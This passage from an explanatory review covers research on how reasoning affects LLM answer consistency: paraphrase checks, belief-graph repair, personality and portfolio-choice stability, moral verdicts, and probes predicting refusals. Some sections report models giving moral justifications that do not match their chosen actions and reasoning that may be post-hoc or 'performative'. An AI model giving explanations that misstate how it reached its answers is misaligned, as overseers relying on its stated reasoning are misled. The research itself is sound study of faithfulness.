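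3. It cuts the chain at that token, tries ten tokens in its place, and has the model finish each version under the original question and under every paraphrase.
4. It keeps the version whose answer to the original question matches the answers to the most paraphrases.

Changing one token can change a model's whole solution. In one problem, 7,000 of 10,000 spectators are men, and the rest are women and children, with five times as many children as women. A model began by looking for the number of women, mistook all 3,000 remaining spectators for women, and arrived at 15,000 children. When the researchers changed its chain of thought to begin with the "remaining" spectators, the model reached the correct answer, 2,500.

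Answers that survived rewording were more often correct. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, over 90% of the continuations with a correct answer agreed with at least one of five paraphrases, compared with about 30% of those with a wrong answer. Correct answers were therefore about three times as likely to survive as wrong ones. The share of surviving answers that are correct also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. At these rates, about 75% of surviving answers would be correct if half of the candidate answers were, and about 25% if only one in ten were.

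The paraphrase check accounts for a small part of the method's gain. The full method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77.4% to 88.2%, and replacing the check with a majority vote still gave 87.2%. Across five benchmarks, the check added between 0.8 and 2.4 points. The choice of where to restart the chain mattered more. When the researchers changed only the restart points, choosing tokens at random, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 82.1%, a little under half of the full gain. On three of the other four benchmarks, random restarts gave more than half of the gain, so much of the improvement probably comes from trying many continuations, wherever they start. The paraphrase check may also work less well for models that reason at length, if they give the same wrong answer across different wordings as they do across repeated samples.

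### Replacing part of a question with the model's own answer

A model's answer to a compound question should also fit its answers to the parts. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2022 and 2023 on models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For the expression (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), they first asked the model for 2 × 3. If it answered 6, they substituted that and asked for 6 + (6 / 2). The model was *compositionally consistent* if its answer to the part was correct and its answers to the original and substituted expressions matched.

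The best models passed less than half the time on arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on a second task, translating questions about US geography into a database language. In 90% of the arithmetic failures, the model solved the part correctly when asked for it alone but still gave two different final answers to the full expression.

The definition mixes consistency with accuracy. Suppose a model says that 2 × 3 is 7, and then answers 10 both to (2 × 3) + 3 and to 7 + 3. Its answers are consistent with each other, but Chen and colleagues count them as inconsistent because 7 is wrong. The models also answered directly, which was hard because the expressions had operands up to 999 and several layers of brackets. A model that writes out a chain of thought substitutes the intermediate results as it goes. The low rates therefore describe these older models answering directly, and are weak evidence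 about a current model in thinking mode.

### Giving reasons for both answers

Some procedures check a model's answer against other statements that the model accepts. The simplest check compares a statement with its negation, and older models often failed it. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* gives the example of Llama-2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

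*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses a model's inconsistent answers to sort good explanations from bad ones. "Maieutic" refers to Socrates' way of drawing out what people believe and discarding whatever leads to contradiction. To decide whether Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*, the program has the model complete both "True, because" and "False, because". The second might produce "Captain Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*". The program then asks the model whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true. If the model labels one true and the other false, the program keeps the explanation. Otherwise, it asks for reasons for and against the explanation, building a tree up to two levels deep, and prunes the branches that never reach a statement that passes this test.

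Each stable explanation E gets a weight based on how differently the model treats it and its negation:

w = [p(true | E) − p(true | not E)] / [p(true | E) + p(true | not E)]

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weight of 0.8, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.2. The logical links between statements also have weights. A MAX-SAT solver then labels every statement true or false to maximize the total weight of the satisfied constraints, and the label on the original statement is the answer.

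With GPT-3, this method was much more accurate than majority voting. On CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims that require common sense and factual knowledge, it scored 85.2%, compared with 70.5% for voting and 64.8% for a single chain of thought. In the main experiments, a smaller model trained to recognize when one sentence supports or contradicts another supplied the logical links, so some of the improvement may have come from that model.

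### Repairing contradictions

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built larger networks of this kind, which they called belief graphs. For each possible answer to a question, their program prompts the model for statements that would together imply it, then for statements that would imply those, and so on. It adds the negation of every statement. It also prompts the model to judge whether each statement is true and whether each inference holds, and records the model's confidence in each judgment. The graphs average more than 350 nodes. A solver then removes contradictions by reversing some true/false judgments and dropping some inferences. It looks for the set of changes that overrides the least total confidence.

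In one of their examples, the model accepted that heating ice melts it and that melting leaves a puddle, but denied that heating ice leaves a puddle. It also accepted the rule that the first two statements imply the third. With made-up confidences, the possible repairs are:

| Repair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accept that heating ice leaves a puddle | 0.60 |
| Deny that melting leaves a puddle | 0.90 |
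| Deny that heating ice melts it | 0.95 |
| Drop the rule | 0.97 |

Any one of these changes removes the contradiction, and combining them only increases the penalty. The solver picks the first, which corrects the mistake. But if the model had denied the puddle with a confidence of 0.92, the repair with the lowest penalty would have been to deny that melting leaves a puddle. That would have made the graph just as consistent, but by replacing a true belief with a false one.

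In a similar case from practice, the model was highly confident that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir can always provide freshwater. To keep both claims, the solver reversed the model's correct judgment that a delta cannot always provide freshwater.

Across three sets of science questions, the share of applicable rules that the beliefs obeyed rose from 86–88% to about 96%. Some increase was expected because the solver directly minimized rule violations. Accuracy, a better test of whether the repairs were right, barely changed (+0.5, +1.0 and −0.2 points). In a sample of 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved a missing rule and about 30% a false belief that the solver had failed to correct.

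A graph built for one question does not prevent contradictions between answers to separate questions, and neither does voting. Suppose a model answers three questions about a burglary in three runs:

| | Was Dana in the building? | Did Dana have a key? | Was Dana in the building with a key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Run 2 | yes | no | no |
| Run 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

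Each run makes sense, but the majority answers contradict each other.

In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) use a solver to check each new answer from a model against the facts of the case and all earlier answers. If the new answer conflicts with these, the solver finds a set of answers that cannot all be true, and the program asks the model for a revision that retracts as few earlier answers as possible. They tested this on 390 short cases, each with several related questions. The share of question sets whose answers could all be true together rose from 56% to 94%, while accuracy on individual questions changed little.

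A model could score perfectly on this measure by answering "unknown" every time, since that commits it to nothing, but the share of such answers stayed at 17% to 19%. A less visible problem is that the solver checks logical formulas that the language model writes to represent its answers, rather than the English text, so a mistranslation can hide a contradiction or create one.

### A consistent system around an unchanged model

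The experiments with belief graphs never changed the language model's weights. If someone bypassed the solver and asked the model whether heating ice leaves a puddle, it would still answer no. Voting likewise doesn't change the distribution of individual chains. The consistency belongs to the whole system, which is the model plus the program that selects or edits its answers. That may be enough for a hospital or law firm that only sees the system's output.

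Such a program could do harm when applied to self-reports. If a model's output states in one run that it can feel pain and in another that it cannot, a voting program would return the more frequent answer, and a solver would return the one with the lower penalty. Either would hide the contradiction, which is a reason to doubt both answers.

Belief graphs do not provide privileged access either. Kassner and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true, so anyone who can ask the model or a copy of it the same questions can build the same graph. Kassner and colleagues claim that the repaired graph faithfully explains the system's answer, which is correct because the solver's labels determine that answer. They do not claim that the graph faithfully explains how the language model reasons internally.

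Self-paraphrasing and the revisions in Salla and colleagues' method go a little further, because the model's next answer can depend on the new text. That effect lasts only as long as the text remains in the input. A lasting change would require training. Wang and colleagues suggested training a model on answers chosen by vote, so that a single run becomes more accurate, and Kassner and colleagues suggested feeding repaired beliefs back into the model. Either could also teach the model the errors that won the vote or survived the repair. Testing whether the model itself had become more consistent would require removing the outside program and asking questions whose answers had never been voted on or repaired.

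## Personality questionnaires and economic choices, where reasoning can add variation

On questions with correct answers, thinking mostly made answers less sensitive to wording. But many questions people ask a chatbot have no correct answer, such as what its character is like or which of two options it prefers. On these questions, different chains of thought can lead to different answers even if none contains a mistake.

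### Seventy-one statements in 250 orders

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave language models two questionnaires that psychologists use on people. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, such as "Is talkative" and "Worries a lot", and measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements, such as "Most people can be manipulated", and measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model rates its agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

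In PERSIST, a test by Tosato and colleagues, the model rates one statement at a time, and its earlier ratings stay in the conversation. They ran the questionnaires in 250 random orders (70 runs for the Claude models) and computed the standard deviation of each statement's ratings across runs. A standard deviation of 0 means the model gave the same rating every time. The maximum is 2, which occurs when half the ratings are 1 and half are 5.

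They also measured perplexity, which they define as exp(−log p), or 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to its rating. A rating with a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, and one with a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity therefore means the model was confident when it produced the digit.

Most of the study used temperature 0. For the reasoning comparison, Tosato and colleagues used 0.6 both with and without reasoning, because reasoning models do poorly at temperature 0. The results were:

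| Family | Comparison | Variation between runs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | low, medium and high effort | rose with effort | fell |
| Qwen3, five sizes from 1.7B to 32B | reasoning off and on | rose | fell for most |
| Qwen3 30B and 235B (mixture-of-experts) | reasoning off and on | rose | fell for most |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | two separately trained models | rose | no significant change |
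| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | reasoning off and on | rose | not available |

The GPT-OSS result is the most convincing, because variation rose in the same models at each step from low to medium to high reasoning effort. The DeepSeek result is the weakest, because V3 and R1 differ in training as well as in whether they reason. All the increases are statistically significant, but the paper reports them with p-values and charts and does not give their sizes in numbers. With so many ratings, even a small increase can be significant.

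The 2025 preprint of the study, which did not include GPT-OSS or Claude, had less clear-cut results. On the original questionnaires, Tosato and colleagues found no significant overall change in variation with reasoning (p = 0.109). The change was U-shaped across model sizes, with reasoning adding variation in the smallest and largest models. On versions adapted for language models, where "Is talkative" became "I generate lengthy, detailed responses", reasoning increased variation (p = 0.016). Perplexity fell with reasoning on both versions.

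### More confident in each run, less stable across runs

It may seem odd that a model can become more confident in its ratings while the ratings vary more. Tosato and colleagues noticed from the chains of thought that models justified the same statement differently in different runs and then gave different ratings. They did not test this explanation, but it would produce exactly the pattern they found. The law of total variance shows why. If Y is the rating and C is the chain of thought, then

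Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C])

The first term is the variation in the rating when the chain is fixed. To estimate it, one would sample the final digit many times from each of many chains, then average the variances across chains. The second term is the variation in the average rating from one chain to another. Perplexity depends on the digit's probability given the chain, so it reflects only the first kind of uncertainty.

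Suppose a model rates "Is talkative" directly, giving 4 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Now suppose the model reasons first. In half the runs, it writes that its replies tend to be long, then gives 4 with probability 1. In the other half, it writes that it never starts a conversation, then gives 2 with probability 1. The variance within each line of reasoning is now zero, but the variance between them is 1, so the overall standard deviation is 1. The perplexity of a direct rating was 1.43 for a 4 and 3.33 for a 3, while every rating given after reasoning has a perplexity of 1.

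The chains need not determine the answer this firmly. If each one left a 5% chance of answering 3, the first term would be about 0.05 and the second about 0.90, giving a standard deviation of 0.97.

This is the difference between being decided within a run and being stable across runs. The same distinction matters when researchers use a model's own probabilities to judge its answers. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) contrasts semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty across sampled answers, with methods based on token probabilities within one chain. In the chains it examines, much of what a token-confidence filter detects is chain length. This is another reason not to treat confidence within one chain as a sign that the next chain would agree.

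PERSIST does not show how much of the added variation came from the reasoning chains. Every run used a new order of statements, so the reported standard deviation combines the effect of the order with the effect of sampling a new chain. Reasoning might increase the effect of order, for example by making a model respond more strongly to the ratings it has already given. Running each order several times would separate the two effects.

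### Sampling noise, missing answers and averages

One objection is that long texts accumulate sampling noise. A direct rating takes one random draw, while a chain of 500 tokens takes 500. If the model had a 1% chance of departing from its usual wording at each token, fewer than one chain in a hundred would keep that wording to the end. Sampling at temperature 0.6 also reduces the noise in a direct rating. It raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results, which turns the 70/30 split in the example into about 80/20 and lowers the standard deviation from 0.46 to 0.40.

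This is a good explanation of why the chains differ, but it doesn't explain why the ratings change with them. Chains about mathematics contain just as many random draws, and their wording varies too, yet the final answers often match. Something about these statements lets an early change in wording alter the final rating. A useful control would have the model write an unrelated passage of the same length before each rating. If variation rose as much as it does with reasoning, the content of the reasoning would not be the cause.

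The lack of a correct answer probably matters a great deal. A language model asked to rate "I have never gotten into trouble with the law" can reasonably agree, because it has no criminal record, or choose the midpoint, because the statement doesn't apply to it, and the question gives no reason to prefer either reading. The PERSIST result therefore doesn't show that reasoning destabilizes answers in general. It still matters for self-reports, because questions about a model's own character are often of this kind, and contradictory reports are poor evidence however confident each one is.

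Averaging could make reasoned ratings stable again. In the invented example, the mean of five reasoned ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.45, roughly the same as one direct rating. Averaging over the statements that measure a trait also helps, provided that their ratings don't all shift together. *PTCBENCH* (2026) averaged personality measurements over five trials under neutral conditions and found very little variance between repeated measurements. This result is about traits, so ratings of single statements could still vary much more.

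An average can also misrepresent the model's answers. In the example, the average is close to 3, but no chain gave that rating. A majority vote would not help, since 4 and 2 are equally common. Users also normally see only one reply from one chain. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two jobs to take gets a single confident recommendation, with no sign that another run might have recommended the other job.

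### Choosing between two portfolios

Economic choices make it possible to measure how decided a model is separately from what it prefers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, each with an expected return and a standard deviation in percent. They assumed that the value of a portfolio to the model is

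V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β is risk aversion. A model with β = 0 looks only at the return, and a higher β means that it gives up more return to avoid risk. They then fitted the model's log-odds of choosing A over B:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = α + κ(V_A − V_B)

The scale κ measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. As κ increases from near zero, the model goes from choosing almost at random, apart from any position bias, to nearly always picking the portfolio it values more. The constant α measures position bias as the log-odds of choosing the first option when both are equally good, so it should be zero.

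To isolate α, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair twice, the second time with the portfolios swapped. Suppose the log-odds for A are 1.5 in the original order and −0.5 after the swap. Swapping reverses the portfolios' effect on the log-odds but leaves the effect of position unchanged, so half the difference, 1.0, is due to the portfolios and half the sum, 0.5, is due to position.

Position can strongly affect choices even in stronger models. When both options were the same portfolio and the model had to answer with a single letter, GPT-4o chose one label more than 99% of the time, on average. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but position also affected some choices between different portfolios. In the seven downloadable models, it never decided the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk (0 of 1,260 comparisons), but it decided 14% of choices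 that traded return against risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally valuable.

### Position bias with written reasoning

In a robustness check, Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table gives their estimates for direct answers, then for answers with reasoning. The percentages and the last column are calculated from those estimates. The percentages are the chance of choosing the first option when both are equally good. The last column, α/κ, is how much higher the other option's expected return would have to be, in percentage points, to cancel the bias.

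| Model | Position bias α | First option chosen | Scale κ | α/κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 → 2.628 | 54% → 93% | 0.039 → 0.182 | 4.5 → 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 → 1.520 | 59% → 82% | 0.098 → 0.237 | 3.9 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 → 2.134 | 67% → 89% | 0.249 → 0.260 | 2.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 → −1.141 | 58% → 24% | 0.311 → 0.608 | 1.0 → −1.9 |

Reasoning raised κ in all four models, though only slightly in Gemma, so differences in value had more influence on their choices. But α/κ also grew in size in every model, which means that position gained influence relative to the portfolios themselves. If reasoning had only multiplied all the log-odds by the same factor, α/κ would have stayed the same, and the increase in α could have been harmless.

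Reasoning lowered risk aversion in two models and raised it in two others. It fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 in Llama and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 in Ministral, but rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 in Gemma and from 0.0031 to 0.0039 in Qwen.

An example shows what the Llama estimates imply. Portfolio S (safe) has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio R (risky) has 9% and 25%. Without reasoning, Llama's β makes S more valuable by 2.2 points, but its κ is so small that the choice is nearly random. It picks S 56% of the time when S comes first and 48% when R comes first. With reasoning, its lower β makes R more valuable by only 0.14 points, and position has a much larger effect, so the model picks whichever portfolio comes first about 93% of the time.

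Repeating the same prompt would make the model look much more consistent with reasoning than without it. Two runs that both listed portfolio S first would agree about 87% of the time with reasoning and 51% without. If one run listed S first and the other listed portfolio R first, they would agree only about 13% of the time with reasoning and 50% without. So a model can make a clear choice in each run and repeat it when the prompt is unchanged, even though that choice depends almost entirely on the order of the options.

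*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports these two kinds of stability separately. It has a model choose between a gamble and a sure amount, 50 times at each of 11 sure amounts, and estimates the sure amount at which the model would choose either equally often. *Sampling stability* is how precisely repeated answers to the same prompts determine that amount. *Perturbation stability* is how little the amount changes when the experimenters vary the way they ask. In the Llama example, reasoning would improve sampling stability and reduce perturbation stability.

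Buchanan and Foster suggest that written reasoning may make a choice depend more on the path the text happens to take, or may rationalize an existing bias. For instance, a model that discusses option A first might build a case for it before considering B. Their test does not separate these explanations, and their brief account of it does not specify whether the estimates with reasoning come from the probabilities after one chain per question or from many sampled chains. If they come from one chain, the higher κ shows only that the model was more decided after writing that chain, and the 87% agreement between runs could be too high.

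The estimates with reasoning also come without standard errors, and the four models are small.

Qwen's reversal is weaker evidence than the increases in the other three models. Buchanan and Foster had selected the portfolio pairs to make their estimates precise. When they drew pairs at random, Qwen's position bias without reasoning averaged −0.987, close to the −1.141 with reasoning on the selected pairs. Qwen was therefore already biased toward the second option on many pairs without reasoning, and reasoning may have extended that bias to others.

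### Choices that reasoning left alone or improved

Reasoning does not always disturb choices of this kind. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compared models with and without thinking, including Qwen3 in both modes, on a benchmark of judgment and choice, and the thinking models were consistently more rational. They could still have a larger position bias. Even without reasoning, Buchanan and Foster's models always favoured a portfolio that was better in both respects, and they seldom preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A model whose close decisions depend on the order of the options can therefore score well on a test made up of such clear cases.

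*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with matched models without reasoning on 30 items that test for human cognitive biases. The reasoning model was slightly more biased in every family, but the average difference of 0.031 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074).

The clearest counterexample to PERSIST is *GYROval* (2026), which tests cultural values by having models choose what to do in detailed scenarios. Choices made with and without reasoning agreed 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. This agreement limits how much the choices made with reasoning can have varied between runs. If each independent run with reasoning has on average a 90% chance of matching a fixed choice made without it, two such runs must match each other at least 81% of the time.

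The detail in the scenarios may be part of the reason. An earlier study by the same team used short questions about attitudes, and the answers depended much more on the language of the prompt. A scenario that states who is involved and what is at stake leaves less for a chain of thought to fill in than a questionnaire item like "Is talkative" does. Nobody has yet compared the two formats on the same models with reasoning on and off, so this explanation is a guess.

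## Moral verdicts and refusals with and without reasoning

Although moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, models' verdicts on them changed little when one experimenter switched thinking on. The ethical theories that the models cited for those verdicts changed more often. Granting or refusing a request is also partly a moral judgment, and researchers have looked inside models to find out how early the outcome can be predicted.

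### A hundred dilemmas with thinking off and on

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Sai Sourabh Madur gave five models 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, questions about loyalty and taboos, and policy disputes such as autonomous weapons. Each model had the same weights with thinking off and on. It had to return a form with its verdict, a yes or no on whether the act was permissible, a confidence rating, the ethical framework it applied, a few sentences of reasoning, and the principle behind them. It could choose from utilitarian (judging acts by their total effect on well-being), deontological (judging them by duties and rights), virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist, and "other" frameworks.

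Madur sampled three forms per scenario in each mode and compared the majority answers. The table's last two columns give counts out of ten, first with thinking off and then with it on. A demographic set is one scenario in three versions that vary a trait such as age, race or social class.

| Model | Mean thinking tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Paraphrase pairs that matched | Demographic sets with a mismatch |
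|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 |

The models' reasoning varied so much in length that the rows are hard to compare. Claude averaged 33 tokens, or a sentence or two, so the 1% of verdicts it changed is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do. Qwen and DeepSeek wrote the most and changed the most verdicts, but Gemini wrote six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer. Gemini's lowest setting still allows a little thinking, which makes its two modes more alike.

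Ten paraphrase pairs are too few to detect moderate inconsistency. A model that matches on only 80% of pairs in the long run has a better than one in three chance of matching on at least nine of ten.

The demographic results rest on equally small counts, and some of the mismatches may be defensible. In one set, about a parent who steals from a supermarket, DeepSeek with thinking mode off allowed the theft for an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days and for a working-class parent whose pay was late, but not for a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. The three differ in need as well as class, so a uniform verdict would not obviously be fairer. Madur calls thinking mode a defensible default where fairness matters, but the evidence for that is weak, since the number of mismatched sets fell by only one or two in three of the models.

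Thinking also seemed to make the models agree more. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But some of the original disagreement was probably chance, and scenarios picked for their disagreement in one run will tend to show less of it in the next, with or without thinking. Chance could also explain why the models disagreed with thinking on in four of the 79 scenarios where they had been unanimous. A second run with thinking off would show how much of each change to expect without reasoning.

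### When the framework changes and the verdict does not

In all five models, the framework label changed more often than the verdict. The models may be picking a theory to suit the verdict, which would be post-hoc rationalization, but a changed label can still be accurate because different theories often recommend the same act. In the classic trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five workers to one. All five models allowed this and called their reasoning utilitarian. GPT-5.5 also made a deontological point, that the one worker is not used as a means in the way victims in some other versions are, so either label would have fitted its answer.

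Counting label changes only on dilemmas where the theories conflict would be a better test than counting them over all 100. Asked about pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, for example, Gemini approved on utilitarian grounds and the other four models objected on deontological grounds. If a model switched between these two labels on this dilemma but kept its verdict, the label could hardly be the reason for the verdict.

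Labels may also change more often than verdicts because a choice among six overlapping labels is noisier than a yes or no, though the number of labels contributes little. Without thinking, DeepSeek chose "utilitarian" 43% of the time and "deontological" 46%. If it assigned labels at random in those proportions, two labels would differ about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin-toss verdicts. Label changes would then be 1.2 times as common as verdict changes, but in DeepSeek they were 2.4 times as common.

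The overlap between the labels matters more, because it leaves many scenarios close to a tie. Suppose a model labels a scenario "utilitarian" half the time and "deontological" half the time. Its three samples will disagree 75% of the time, and the majority labels from two sets of three will differ 50% of the time, even if thinking has no effect. With an 80/20 split, these figures are 48% and 19%. So the number of scenarios where noise alone changes the majority label should be roughly 40% to 67% of the number where samples disagree.

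Within a single mode, Madur's three samples disagreed about the label on 4 to 22 scenarios and about the verdict on 0 to 7, depending on the model and mode. Noise would account for about 9 to 15 label changes and 3 to 5 verdict changes at the top of those ranges, and very few at the bottom. It may account for more, because three of the models ran at temperature 0, which hides near-ties between labels that a small change in the preceding text could reverse. Noise therefore probably explains a good part of the gap between labels and verdicts. Adding an irrelevant paragraph to the prompt, with the mode fixed, would help measure how much.

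Other evidence that stated moral reasons are unreliable does not depend on this gap. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) classified the reasons that models gave on more than 600 trolley problems. Reasoning written before the answer tended to appeal to duties, whereas explanations written afterwards shifted toward consequences. A model may therefore give a different ethical theory depending on whether it is asked before or after it answers. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models' moral justifications systematically did not match the actions they chose. This mismatch persisted across model sizes and ways of prompting, which makes it harder to dismiss as noise.

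### Values in short and long answers

Researchers can also infer a model's values from many of its answers instead of asking it for a label. Nair and Wang (2025) did this in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, using short and long answers from five families of small models (at most about nine billion parameters).

For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it expresses values such as honesty and courage, while keeping quiet expresses privacy and independence. Nair and Wang scored 301 values with TrueSkill, a system for rating players in team games. They treated each action's values as a team and counted the chosen action's team as the winner, so values that keep winning with different teammates get high ratings.

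For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, with instructions to put their preferred values first. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument. Values that first appeared earlier scored higher. If honesty first appeared in argument 1 of 5 in one answer and argument 3 of 5 in another, its average position would be 0.4 and its score −0.4.

The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, whatever the number of arguments. A model's scores from five arguments also correlated weakly with its scores from ten or twenty, which were closer to each other. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences modestly improved the agreement between short and long answers.

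This doesn't necessarily mean that the models' values changed with length, because one method measures choices and the other measures the order in which a model lists arguments when told to rank them. Both measures are also noisy, which lowers the correlation between them. If each had a reliability of 0.5, meaning that two repetitions of the same measurement correlated at 0.5, the two measures would correlate at only 0.5 even if the underlying values were identical. Noise could explain the results for one model, OLMo, whose long answers agreed poorly with its short answers and also with each other when repeated.

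Writing a longer answer is also not the same as reasoning, because the model gave the arguments as its answer and did not use them to reach a decision. Even so, a multiple-choice test of a model's values may predict little about the values it stresses in an essay.

### Predicting a refusal from the first token

Before refusing a request, a model has often written several paragraphs weighing whether to help. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether this reasoning affects the outcome in four downloadable models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, which it should answer. Four safety classifiers judged whether each final reply was a refusal.

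While a network processes a token, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Ri and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the hidden state at the first token of the thinking. This probe converts a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability of refusal. They tested it on requests they had not used to train it.

They report its success as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick at random one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered. The AUROC is the chance that the probe gave the refused request the higher score:

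AUROC = P(s_refused > s_answered) + ½ P(s_refused = s_answered)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three refused requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three answered ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If we pair each refused request with each answered one, the refused request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. AUROC doesn't require a cutoff between "refuse" and "answer" or depend on how common refusals are.

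The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and the type of request. With a cutoff, the average of its accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on answers was 76% to 88%. A similar classifier that saw only the first word of the thinking did little better than chance, so that word does not explain the probe's accuracy.

But the model has already read the whole request by then, so the hidden state also contains information about it. The probe therefore predicts refusal from the model's representation of the request, and for some requests the outcome is easy to predict. A useful comparison would be to apply the outside reader test by having a text classifier, or another language model, read the request and predict whether this particular model will refuse. If it did as well as the probe, the probe's success would be no evidence that the model had already decided.

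### What happens during the thinking

Ri and colleagues next sampled eight chains of thought per request, cut each one off at 20%, 40% and so on up to its full length, and sampled eight final replies after each cut. They measured disagreement among the replies as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse. This value is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 after the first fifth of the chain of thought and fell further with longer prefixes. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a refusal rate of about 5% or 95%.

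They take this as evidence that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth. The measure supports a narrower claim, because it only compares replies generated after cutting the chain at the same point. If all eight replies after 20% of a chain complied and all eight after the full chain refused, the measure would be zero at both points, even though the later thinking had reversed the outcome.

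The measure also reveals little about the effect of the first fifth of the thinking. Suppose that four of a request's eight chains always lead to refusal and the other four always lead to compliance. The measure is again zero, even though the outcome depends entirely on which chain the model wrote. In terms of the variance formula used for the personality ratings, Ri and colleagues measured the variation within chains, not between them. Their result is therefore compatible with either the request or the opening lines of the thinking determining the outcome.

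To compare earlier and later points in the thinking directly, Ri and colleagues had three commercial models label each sentence as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the chains swung from one side to the other at least once. For every swing, the researchers cut the chain just before and just after it and sampled 100 final replies from each point.

About 74% of the swings came when the outcome was already settled, meaning that at least 95% of the replies sampled before the swing had the same outcome. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. Nearly all the others moved it in the direction the text suggested. With 100 replies sampled before and 100 after each swing, a refusal rate near 50% has to move by about 14 percentage points to be significant, so the test would miss smaller effects.

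Ri and colleagues call the swings without a significant effect "performative", which is too strong as a general description. A judge may seriously consider the defense's best argument, reject it, and end up where she began. One could test whether a model does the same by changing the facts so that the objection holds and seeing whether the outcome changes. The 74% also describes the moment before each swing, not the start of the thinking, so earlier sentences may have settled the outcome.

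### Why a predictable outcome can still depend on reasoning

A model's thinking can lead to a refusal even if a probe can predict that refusal before the thinking starts. A teacher can predict that a careful pupil will get 408 when multiplying 17 by 24 on paper, because the method is reliable, but the pupil may still need to write out the steps. Similarly, a request for bomb-making instructions might reliably lead to a chain of thought that identifies the danger, which then leads to a refusal.

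A successful probe might be detecting what the model is about to write rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, probing Qwen3.5-4B just before its reasoning named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the upcoming candidate 97% of the time. Another, trained on the same hidden states to identify the final answer, was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. In a different model, answering multiple-choice questions with thinking on, the final answer was easier to identify than the upcoming candidate. It is not known which of these cases refusal resembles. A probe at the first token might be detecting an upcoming sentence such as "This request asks for something dangerous", which, once written, would influence what follows.

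Researchers can use *steering* to test whether the information a probe finds affects the output. They add the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model writes. Some directions that predict behavior do not control it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found a direction that separated cases where a model carried an error through its reasoning from cases where it did not, but steering along it did not change the error rate at any strength. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found no relationship between a probe's AUROC and how well steering worked, although that comparison covered only four kinds of cue.

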